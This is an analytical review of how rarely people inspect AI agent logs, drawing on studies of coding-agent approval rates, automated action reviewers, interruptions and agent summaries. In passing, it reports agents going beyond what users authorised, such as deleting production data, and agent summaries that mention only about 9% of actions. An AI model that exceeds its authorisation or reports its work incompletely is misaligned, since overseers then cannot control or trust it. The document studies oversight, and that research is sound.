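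In the interviews, some people who wanted a record of the agent's activity also tended not to look at what it did. One practitioner wanted "everything to always be logged somewhere" to provide an audit trail, but was comfortable letting the agent write tests with little active monitoring. Another imagined a map of the file system that would show "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw". With three hours left before a deadline, this person said, "I'm not going to read anything", and would ship the code if it worked when tested.

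Wanting a log is consistent with not reading it, because the log can still be useful after something goes wrong. Survey respondents also only have to tick a box to ask for one. The demand for logs is real, but a company can't cite it as evidence that its customers will supervise their agents.

Some of the other wishes suggest that people would rather have less to supervise. Among respondents, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources, and one wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention all the time. Salerno and colleagues recommend that the activity record highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent accessed, instead of simply showing more.

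### What experienced developers do instead

If developers don't follow every step, they must have some other way of deciding that the work is good enough. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 of them in hour-long interviews in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and all but one used agents several times a week. They described four forms of oversight:

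- **A priori control** takes place before the task. The developer writes standing instructions, limits what the agent may touch or lists things it must never delete.
- **Co-planning** means agreeing on a plan with the agent and breaking the work into small pieces.
- **Real-time monitoring** means watching the actions or the reasoning as they appear and stopping the agent if it goes wrong.
- **Post hoc review** is the inspection of the finished work.

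Real-time monitoring, the form most like reading a live log, was rare. Most participants never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who did mostly glanced at it. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the developers had already split the work into small tasks, which often finished within a minute. If so, their habits may not predict what people do when an agent works for hours. Watching is also less useful if the agent is hard to correct midway, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

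The developers put most of their effort into reviewing work afterwards, and here too they relied on shortcuts. One was to judge the work by the plan. One participant looked at the plan and the result, but not at the steps in between: "I don't go through it line by line. That's what everyone does." Another said that critiquing every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast", and had switched to detailed specifications for the agent to follow. This saves a lot of reading, but it assumes that the plan is right and the agent keeps to it. In the Lisbon example, a plan to book a flight for the date in the invitation would have looked fine.

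Some developers treated passing tests as another substitute for reading. One always asked the agent to run the tests and report the results, because a failed test is easier to spot than a fault in the code. Another argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Relying on tests would be better than reading while tired, if the tests cover what the user wants. But when the same agent writes the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in both.

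Many participants also skimmed the output and the agent's explanations. One compared the changes with the reasons the agent gave and could then see that "it did the right thing based on what it said". This check catches an agent that says one thing and does another, but it can miss one that misunderstands the task, because the agent's actions may still match its explanations.

The last shortcut was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, where the developer was least able to check its work. "I usually will have to trust the model," said one participant about software libraries she didn't know. Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language that was new to him. He had reviewed every line and the lines "looked legit", but he admitted that he couldn't judge Go code. A survey would count him as a careful reader, even though he didn't understand the code well enough to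 know whether it needed correcting.

One developer, who worked on part of a larger system, took no shortcuts. "I read every single line. I approve every single line," he said. He expected questions from colleagues, who made decisions in meetings that relied on his knowing exactly how the code worked. Another participant was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on a demo or a prototype. Both matched their effort to the consequences.

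Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that are too fast and complex to follow in full, rather than as laziness, and they call for a discussion of which ones are safe enough to encourage. That seems right, but interviews can't show which shortcuts are safe, because they contain no count of the mistakes that got through. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues observed often felt confident about work that still contained a defect.

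The people in both samples are also unusually well prepared to read agent logs. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online communities, where people with strong views on permissions may be more likely to respond. Programmers can display every changed line, run tests and restore an earlier version, while the traveller has no tests to run on her inbox. If experienced developers find the record too long to follow, ordinary users will probably follow less of it, unless their tasks are much simpler.

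### Users of a personal agent

There is little evidence about people who work outside software. The closest study, *What Did It Actually Do?* (Peng and Li, 2026), concerns OpenClaw, an agent that people install to run commands, browse the web and manage files. Peng and Li interviewed 16 people aged 20 to 38, including non-technical users, technical users and experts who had deployed such agents. Several had used OpenClaw or a similar agent, but others knew it only from tutorials, news or friends.

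Twelve of the 16 participants recognised that such agents were risky but couldn't explain concretely what a skill can do. Some thought it was a set of reusable instructions, while others suspected it ran code. One had assumed the agent would keep stopping to ask. Another had thought about documents and passwords for online services, but not about a program that might stay running in the background. People with such gaps in understanding would have trouble with a raw log even if they opened it, because they wouldn't know which entries were unusual.

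They were equally unsure what changes an agent would leave behind. "Afterward I may have no idea what else it changed," one said, and another worried that many small changes would later make the computer behave differently for no obvious reason. Several doubted they could tell whether they had fully removed the agent, since deleting the application might leave files, settings or stored credentials in place.

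Participants wanted to be able to check afterwards as well as see more warnings beforehand. One said that a history of past events would be less useful than an overview of "what is still there now". Unlike the chronological logs discussed so far, such an overview would leave out a file that the agent created and later deleted, because nothing remains to be done about it. It would show only lasting changes that the user might still want to undo.

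These wishes should be discounted somewhat. Peng and Li showed participants sketches of audit screens and asked which were most useful, so a preference for audit screens is unsurprising. Much of the discussion was also about imagined tasks, and the interviews covered what people feared and wanted, not how often they had opened an existing record.

Peng and Li used the answers to build a prototype called AgentTrace, which divides the record into five views. The first is a timeline that groups the agent's operations into readable steps, and the second lists the files, accounts and other resources it touched. The other three show the authority for each action, what prompted it, and which changes remain. For the traveller, the last view could list the flight charge and the 310 archived messages, but it would still need a way to single out the landlord's notice.

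They then tested AgentTrace on 12 other people, comparing it with a chat-style summary and a simplified log. Participants answered 84.7% of factual questions about the agent's actions correctly with AgentTrace and 61.3% without it. Their average score for spotting risky actions, on a scale from 0 to 5, was 3.8 with AgentTrace and 2.1 without it. Each person saw the same scenarios in both versions, so some already knew what to look for the second time, although Peng and Li varied the order to even this out. The participants were also there to inspect the record, and the scenarios contained risky actions, while an ordinary user whose task seems to have gone well has no such reason to open AgentTrace.

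## How often records are opened: privacy policies, company accounts and personal logs

Researchers can also count how often people open a record, instead of asking them. Web servers and browser plug-ins can track which pages someone opens and when, and researchers have used this data to study software licences, company accounts and personal finances. The closest equivalent to an agent log is a list that shows people who has looked at their data. Estonia has run one since 2017, although some of the evidence on its use comes from a survey.

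### Shoppers and the software licence

A software licence, like a privacy policy, is a long standard text that people can open before they commit themselves. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) studied how many do. They used data from a panel of American households that had agreed to install a plug-in that recorded the address of every web page they visited and how long they spent there. In January 2007, 45,091 of these households visited the website of at least one of the 66 software companies in the study. All 66 companies posted their licences online but let people buy or download the software without opening them.

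Many visitors to a software company's website don't plan to buy anything, and may only want a manual for a program they already own. Bakos and colleagues therefore defined shoppers in several ways, from anyone who opened at least two pages to people who had started to pay:

| Type of visit | Visits | Visits in which someone opened the licence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, at least two pages | 120,545 | 55 | 0.05% |
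| Retailer, at least five pages | 67,769 | 50 | 0.07% |
| Retailer, payment started | 5,509 | 5 | 0.09% |
| Free software, at least two pages | 28,007 | 40 | 0.14% |
| Free software, at least five pages | 13,520 | 30 | 0.22% |

These numbers still overstate how many people read the licence, because they include anyone who stayed on it for at least one second. At the retailers, the median stay was 29 seconds, enough to read about 120 to 145 words at 250 to 300 words a minute. The average licence had 2,277 words.

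Some people visited the same company several times before buying, so Bakos and colleagues also combined each person's visits over the month. Of the 3,534 shoppers who started to pay, six (0.17%) had opened the licence, which was their highest estimate for retail shoppers. With only six cases, the true share could easily be half or double that, but still well below 1%. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) later published a larger version under the same title, with 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, and again found that one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence. Because opening it took so little effort, they concluded that the real obstacle was reading and understanding it.

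In the Pew Research Center's 2023 survey, 18% of Americans said they rarely or never agree to a privacy policy without reading it. That is about a hundred times the share of paying shoppers who opened a licence. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many websites show users a policy and ask them to accept it, whereas these shoppers had to find the licence themselves. Some may have seen it later, when they installed the program. The licence data are also almost twenty years old. But only very large differences of this kind would explain a gap of that size.

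The few people who opened licences seem to have done so more often where they had more reason to worry. Shoppers were more likely to open the licence of a small company, or of free software, than that of a large, established seller, but the rate was tiny even for small companies and free software. Older and wealthier people also opened licences more often. Bakos and colleagues suggest that they may have had more time or found the text easier to read.

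### Whether a few readers can protect the rest

Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that the few customers who read contracts can protect those who don't, which would make low readership matter less. A seller usually offers all its customers the same contract and can't tell which of them will read it. If enough customers read the terms and go elsewhere when the terms are bad, the seller loses more in sales than it saves through those terms, so it has a reason to offer everyone good ones.

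This informed-minority argument became a standard reason not to regulate contracts, and American courts have used it too. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 case about a software licence, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that competition among vendors protects consumers, and that judges don't need to revise the contract for them.

The argument works only if enough buyers read the terms. Schwartz and Wilde give an example in which 20% to 30% of buyers must know them. Bakos and colleagues found that the share of readers was roughly a hundred times smaller, so they examined whether it could still be enough for a software seller.

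In a simple version of their model, readers buy as often as everyone else if the terms are good and never buy if the terms are bad. Good terms then pay off for the seller only if

$$a > \frac{c_{\text{good}} - c_{\text{bad}}}{p - c_{\text{bad}}}$$

where *a* is the share of potential buyers who read the terms, *p* is the price, and the two *c*'s are what it costs the seller to supply one copy on good or bad terms. The top of the fraction is the extra cost of treating customers well, and the bottom is the profit on a sale with bad terms.

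The retailers' main products had a median price of $64. Suppose a copy sold on bad terms costs the seller almost nothing. If better terms cost one dollar more per copy, the change would be worthwhile only if readers made up at least about 1.6% of potential buyers. With readers at 0.17%, the seller would accept an extra cost of at most 11 cents per copy.

Real improvements probably cost more than that. Bakos and colleagues looked at technical support, which a licence can promise. Among 520 programs whose makers sold support separately, the median price of a year's support was 20% of the program's price. They concluded that a seller would rather lose every customer who reads the licence than include support for everyone. This would probably remain true even if such customers were ten to a hundred times as common.

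The model also assumes that readers refuse bad terms, but they may not. A disclosure rule must make more people read, and reading must affect what they decide. Marotta-Wurgler (2012) tested both conditions with browsing data in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* Displaying the licence more prominently had almost no effect on how many shoppers opened it. Those who opened it were just as likely to buy whether the terms were balanced or heavily in the seller's favour. If that is right, even a large number of readers would put no pressure on the seller. However, there were few readers to study, and some may have skimmed the text without noticing how one-sided it was.

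Sellers may still treat their customers well when nobody reads the licence. Bakos and colleagues point out that a company may worry about its reputation. Customers can learn about terms from friends or from earlier purchases, and an angry customer can complain in public without having read the contract first.

### Company accounts and the professional reader

Investors have better reasons to read than software shoppers do. Companies listed in the United States must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC publishes these reports on a free website, EDGAR, and logs each request. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) counted investors' requests in the logs from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average publicly traded company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after filing. Reports from companies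 without traded shares drew almost as many requests.

Calculating a number like 28.4 takes some work because many of the requests come from programs that collect filings automatically. The University of Notre Dame distributes a version of the logs that reduces more than 15 billion entries to about 220 million, partly by removing automated downloads and partly by adding up each day's downloads of the same filing. *Using the EDGAR log file data set*, by Ryans, compares three methods of separating requests made by people from those made by programs. A stricter method will produce a lower count.

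The server also can't record people who read the report somewhere else. In *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, Li and Sun mention company websites, Yahoo Finance and the financial data service Bloomberg as alternatives. The actual number of readers could therefore be much higher than 28.

If enough investors read the reports, wherever they found them, share prices should react soon after a report reveals something new. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen tested this in *Lazy Prices* (2020), using the quarterly and annual reports of American companies. They measured how much each company had changed the wording and structure of its reports, then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in companies whose reports had barely changed and betting against those whose reports had changed a lot.

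The strategy earned up to 1.88% a month (over 22% a year) beyond what standard measures of risk could explain. Changes in annual reports also predicted later earnings, news and bankruptcies. Prices hardly moved when the changed reports came out. They moved later, when news, events or earnings revealed the same information, according to the working paper by Cohen and colleagues.

In Harvard Magazine (2019), Cohen gave the example of Apple, whose 2018 annual report warned investors about the American trade war with China. He said the share price did not plummet until three or four weeks later, when Apple made a public announcement about the same problem. One example chosen in hindsight is weak evidence, but the study covers about two decades of reports from many companies.

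The price data don't show directly who read what. Investors may have seen the changes and misjudged their importance. Cohen and colleagues think inattention is the better explanation, and two other facts support this view. By 2014, annual reports were more than six times as long as in 1995, according to NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*. Most reports also don't state how they differ from the previous year's, and investors were more likely to respond appropriately when a report did. Both years' reports were public, so anyone could have compared them, but apparently few people did.

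A market may not need many readers, because a few professionals can be enough to move a price. *Sophisticated Investor Attention and Market Reaction to Earnings Announcements* (2019) provides some evidence for this from announcements between 2003 and 2016. When more people had downloaded a company's filings before it announced its earnings, the announcement surprised the market less, and the price drifted less afterwards. This is a correlation, and companies that attract many downloads may also attract more analysts and journalists, but it is plausible that reading helps. Even so, professional readers can make prices more accurate and still overlook changes in wording for months.

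Professional reading of company accounts works as well as it does because the market rewards it. An analyst who spots a warning on page 80 can sell the shares before others do. Her sale pushes the price down a little, so someone who has never opened the report gets a fairer price.

None of this happens with a private agent log. The traveller's log covers one flight and one inbox, and no stranger could open it or profit from finding the mistake. Even if thousands of other users read their own logs carefully, they wouldn't discover that her agent had archived her landlord's notice.

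A few careful users could still help with faults that many users share. If one of them notices that the agent takes meeting dates from the first invitation and ignores later changes, she can report it, and the company can fix it for everyone. The company's staff could also look for such patterns across many logs, if privacy rules allow it. The informed-minority argument applies to agents only for these shared faults. Careful users can help improve the product over time, but they don't catch the mistakes in other users' unread logs.

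### The duty to read a bank statement

A bank statement resembles an agent log more than an annual report does. Software writes it, it concerns the customer's own affairs, and the customer is often the only person who can spot a wrong entry. American law therefore gives customers a strong incentive to read their statements. Section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted, requires them to examine their statements with reasonable promptness and tell the bank about forged signatures or altered cheques. A customer who doesn't may have to bear the loss.

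The rule is particularly strict about repeated fraud. Suppose an employee forges his employer's signature on a cheque, and the employer misses it on the next statement. Once the employer has had a reasonable time to check the statement, up to 30 days, he generally can't make the bank repay further cheques that the same employee forges before the bank hears of the problem. If the bank was careless too, the two share the loss. After a year, the employer can't recover the money, no matter how careless the bank was.

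Consumers have better protection when money leaves their accounts electronically. Under Regulation E, the federal rules on electronic transfers, a bank can't make a consumer pay more just because she was careless. But if she doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it, she may be liable for later transfers that the bank could have stopped if she had reported in time.

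This protection might not help someone whose agent pays the wrong person. Regulation E doesn't normally count a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave her card or password to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. A bank could argue that the same applies to an agent she connected to her account.

Both sets of rules determine who pays if nobody notices a fraud, but they don't show that customers read their statements. A company that sells agents could similarly use its terms of service to require users to report errors within 30 days. That would be harder on users than the bank rule is on customers. Each line of a bank statement usually lists a date, an amount and a payee, whereas a log in Sharif's proposed format could leave out the payee's name.

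Login data suggest that people check their accounts less when they expect worse news. In *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel (2017) studied users of a personal finance app in Iceland. The app recorded their logins, income, spending and balances. People logged in more often when their pay arrived and when they had more money available. They logged in less often when they had spent more or were overdrawn, and logins jumped when a balance went from negative to positive.

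People check their accounts less when they are short of money, even though they have more reason to check then. Olafsson and Pagel therefore think that people are avoiding the unpleasant feeling of looking. This may be less of a problem with agent logs, because a user who trusts her agent expects no bad news, whereas an overdrawn customer already knows roughly what she will see. But it could lead a user who suspects that her agent has made a serious mistake to put off checking.

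### Lists of who has looked at a person's data

Estonians can log in to the state portal and open the data tracker (*andmejälgija*), which lists who has looked at their personal data in government databases, when and why. The Bennett School (2020) describes similar services in India and Chile. It notes that a central service lets people see how the government has used their data without having to know how the government is organised.

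Like an agent log, the tracker is a machine-made record that few outsiders could judge. An auditor may not know whether an official had a good reason to look up a woman's address, but the woman herself may recognise at once that she has never dealt with that official's agency.

The Estonian government's memorandum on a bill to expand the tracker, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Sepp, Aas and colleagues, 2026), cites a December 2025 survey by the polling company Kantar Emor. A fifth of residents had used the tracker and looked at the information in it, and 43% had never heard of it. About 35% of those who had heard of it had therefore used it.

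That is a lot more interest than software licences attract, but the figures aren't comparable, because the survey relies on people's own answers and someone who looked once in eight years counts as a user. No regular count of visits to the tracker seems to be public. Sepp and colleagues consider it hard to predict how often people will use the tracker, but they report that use jumps when the media cover a story about personal data. Many people therefore seem to check the tracker after hearing of a problem elsewhere.

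Among ethnic Estonians, 23% had used the tracker, compared with 13% of other residents. Half of those other residents had never heard of it. People under 50 were also more likely to have used it. Older Russian speakers are therefore probably less likely to notice if an official misuses their data.

A more basic limitation is that most databases aren't connected to the tracker. Tähismaa (2026), in *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks*, reports that only 22 of more than 300 are connected, because agencies have been free to decide. The bill the government approved on 26 November 2026 would make connection compulsory, with exceptions. If parliament passes it, the tracker will also cover databases of the police and the Internal Security Service. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that people under surveillance would learn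 of it only after the proceedings had ended.

Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, told reporters that the tracker had helped identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. This is the best evidence here that a log can work when the people it concerns can read it. But "several" in nine years is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases of misuse went unnoticed.

Chancellor of Justice Ülle Madise, whose office checks whether the state respects people's rights, uncovered a larger problem through an investigation. Government agencies had been using the enforcement register to look up people's bank details without a proper legal basis, sending banks tens of thousands of inquiries in a year, according to Baltic News' *Justice chancellor*. Account holders had little chance of discovering this themselves, because agencies could make the inquiries without their knowledge.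 *Täitmisregister ja andmejälgija* (2025), a letter sent to the minister in August 2025, welcomed changes that would show the inquiries in the tracker.

The government then required agencies to connect their systems to the tracker by 1 October 2026 to keep their access to the register. The tax authority and the bailiffs did so, but the police and the Internal Security Service missed the deadline. On 22 October the ministry asked for their access to be closed without delay, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026). Similarly, a company could refuse to let an agent use a payment account until the account holder can see what the agent does with it.

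Citizens who open the tracker can also misunderstand it. For example, when someone logs in to the population register's online service, the program automatically checks for pending applications, and the tracker lists this as a query made in the register's processing software. The person could mistake the entry for a search by an official and complain. Sepp and colleagues expect such misunderstandings to produce extra questions at first, and rely on plain-language explanations to keep the number down.

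An agency needs about two to three hours to answer one of these questions, so a large number would take up a lot of its time. That hasn't happened so far. The Centre of Registers and Information Systems, which runs several of the databases, didn't receive more inquiries after it connected to the tracker. This may be because the entries were clear enough not to raise questions, or because few people looked at them.

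Estonians who find something suspicious have plenty of time to respond. The bill would normally keep entries available for three years after they appear in the portal, which matches the time limit for claiming compensation from the state. Someone who checks the data tracker every other year could still find an improper search and demand an explanation. Such occasional checking would do little for the traveller, who would have to look at her agent's log within hours or days, while she can still change the flight.

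Patients in Denmark and Norway can also go online to see who has opened their health records. Published counts of how many do seem to be lacking too. Such counts would be especially useful because a patient, like an agent's user, can often spot a problem in an entry that looks normal to everyone else.

Google's My Activity page is a record of this kind. It shows users their searches, the videos they watched and other things they did on Google's services, and lets them delete entries. In *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021) asked 153 people to explore their own page and answer questions about it. Most already knew that Google collected data, but the amount and detail surprised them. Afterwards they were less worried about the data collection and saw more benefit in it. Only 25% said they would change a setting or their behaviour.

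The participants may simply have found that the data were less sensitive than they had feared. But a company also benefits when a log reassures its users, whether or not they correct anything. Similarly, a user who scrolls through an agent's log and sees that it is detailed could trust the agent more without having checked any entries.

### What a count of openings leaves out

People can check an agent's work without opening its log, just as investors can read a company's report on Bloomberg instead of the SEC's website. The traveller might notice the wrong date in the airline's confirmation email in time to change the flight. She would still seem inattentive to anyone who counted only log openings.

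A count also doesn't measure a log's deterrent effect. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises governments on digital services, describes the tracker as prevention through visibility. If the tracker deters enough officials, people will find little in it and may stop looking, so a low count would partly reflect success. This applies less to agents, because the threat of inspection would not have prevented a mistake like the wrong flight.

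Timing also matters, because people don't open logs at random. Two users might each run 1,000 agent sessions, five of which contain a serious problem, and each open 20 logs. The first opens logs whenever she has a spare minute and will most likely see none of the five problems. The second opens a log when something seems odd, such as an unexpected charge or a reply that never came, and her 20 logs include three of the five. Both users open 2% of their logs, so a researcher would have to know which sessions went wrong to tell them apart.

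## What coding-agent usage data show

No company seems to have published how often users open an agent's activity log after a task. The closest data are about coding agents, because their makers record when users approve requests, interrupt the agent or turn off particular checks. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Nothing comparable seems to exist for agents that book flights or sort email.

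### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

People may well approve a coding agent's requests without reading them, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval because they went beyond the restricted area where Codex may work freely. The reviewer assesses every request and doesn't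 get tired, yet it approved 713 of the 720 (99%) and refused seven.

The approval rate *A* depends on three things:

$$A = 1 - hc - (1-h)f$$

Here *h* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* is the share of those that the user refuses, and *f* is the share of harmless prompts she refuses anyway, perhaps because she wants the agent to try something else. If 1% of prompts are dangerous, the difference between catching all of them and catching none changes the approval rate by only one percentage point. Two invented users, who each see 1,000 prompts of which ten are dangerous, can have the same approval rate:

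| | Reads every prompt | Refuses 3% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts refused | 10 of 10 | 0.3 of 10, on average |
| Harmless prompts refused | 20 of 990 | 29.7 of 990, on average |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they don't accept everything the product shows them. A plan covers a whole piece of work, whereas permission prompts can interrupt a developer dozens or hundreds of times a day.

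People also care more about the decisions in a plan than about the steps that carry it out. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A user may have firm views on how a new feature should behave but none on the shell command that installs a software library.

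Still, users who reject a plan have usually not caught anything dangerous and may just want a different version. The contrast therefore shows that users exercise judgement over plans, but it does not measure how many dangerous prompts they approve. Anthropic tested that in a separate experiment, where most of the 1,053 participants approved a dangerous command.

### Prompts that users switch off

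The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Some standing rules are narrow, such as permission to run a program that formats code. Others allow any command that starts Python or Node, two systems for running programs. Since the agent can write and run a program that does almost anything, Anthropic considers such a rule practically the same as allowing every command. It reports that 43% have such rules and another 5% allow all shell commands outright.

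Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI did the same, allowing every command that begins with "python". They also warn that frustrated users switch to full access, where the restricted area no longer blocks anything.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links these habits to damage. It analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One such prompt was for the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they don't include sessions in which nothing went wrong.

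A developer can set a standing rule after some thought, for example that her agent may always run the tests. She then sees no request before those actions, so any check has to happen while the agent works or afterwards.

It is becoming normal for coding agents to work without asking the user to approve each action. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. An automated reviewer checks potentially damaging actions and blocks the risky ones, and the agent then looks for another way or asks the user. Ordinary approval prompts resume only after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

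### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic supported the change with a comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from account holders who had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, which holds the live data a business depends on.

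Harm of at least that severity occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and that could explain the whole difference. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and ten in each contain serious harm. If the safety system flags 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic didn't publish the number of flagged sessions or what share of all sessions were flagged.

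Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on live systems, where an agent can do more damage. The grader was a model, and the company was assessing a change to its own product. The result makes it less likely that manual approval gave users much extra protection, but it is weak evidence that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

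Automated review also misses some unauthorised actions. In an earlier test, Anthropic's automated reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee authorised. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

### Experienced users

If people approve prompts by reflex, they might oversee agents less as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

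Interruptions also rose with experience. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. On this reading, users can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

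The switch to automatic approval may itself cause part of the increase in interruptions, because users who no longer approve each action can't stop the agent by refusing and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The most experienced users are unusual too. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February averaged about five a day.

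People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than noticing a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% provided missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same proportions apply to experienced users, they interrupt to provide context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

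*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to make their coding-agent logs public. Claude Code users in this collection interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Much more often, after about 46% of prompts, they waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

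The rate was similar even when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. These developers were evidently paying attention, probably more to the result than to the individual actions. They were also early adopters, who may be more attentive than most users.

People can only object to problems they notice, and a security flaw usually doesn't stop a program from working, so the user has no failure to report. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the code changes and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a scanner's warning isn't always a real flaw.

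Code review provides the best usage data for the view that oversight declines. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines were 22% less frequent in the latest tenth of reviews than in the earliest tenth.

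Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers didn't become more lenient in general. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they didn't measure code quality and can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would also explain more approvals and fewer comments.

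The two readings are compatible. Experienced users approve fewer individual actions and intervene more during the work, and they may still inspect the finished product less closely as their trust grows. None of these datasets includes a count of the problems users missed, so they can't show whether intervening during the work is as effective as approving each action.

### When developers look at the work

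Screen recordings give a better idea of what people look at, but only for a small number of people. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot to extend an unfamiliar program, in sessions of up to two and a quarter hours. Four of them passed more tests than the median and also explained their work well. These four spent about a quarter of the session watching the agent read and edit files and run commands, but only 1.5% of it looking at the code.

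Another developer passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored zero for understanding the solution. "I didn't really look at any files," this person said. One participant, by contrast, watched the agent for 38% of the session and could explain the solution well, but passed only 31 tests.

The five developers who understood their work better spent a share of the session watching the agent that was 16 percentage points larger than the other five's. Watching may help people understand what the agent did, or people who understand more may find watching more worthwhile. The study had only ten participants, who knew they were being recorded, so it can't show how much developers in general watch their agents. Researchers also can't tell from a recording whether someone with the trace on screen is reading it.

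People seem to return to a record mainly after a large change. *Rasoi* (2026) tested a tool that shows how an agent has changed a program's structure. The 12 developers who used it didn't watch the display while they worked. They opened it after a big code reorganisation, a failed bug fix or a series of edits that left them unsure what had changed. Because the tool was new and used in a study, the results don't show how often people open an ordinary log, but they suggest when people might want to.

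### What the agent summary leaves out

Reading everything a coding agent produces would take a long time. In the 400,000 sessions that Anthropic analysed, each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. The agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take almost ten minutes to read, and a typical session had about four turns. Many users will be tempted to read only the agent's summary at the end.

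Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much such a reader would learn. They used an earlier release of the SWE-chat collection, with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, the individual actions that the software logs. They split each summary into separate claims and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Their first measure, omission, is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

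$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions matched by a claim}}{\text{all actions in the log}}$$

The average was 0.906, so a summary referred to about 9% of the actions. Much of this is because the summaries were short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so "I updated all twelve files" would count as one. A summary with four claims can therefore cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or about 7%, even if it is entirely accurate.

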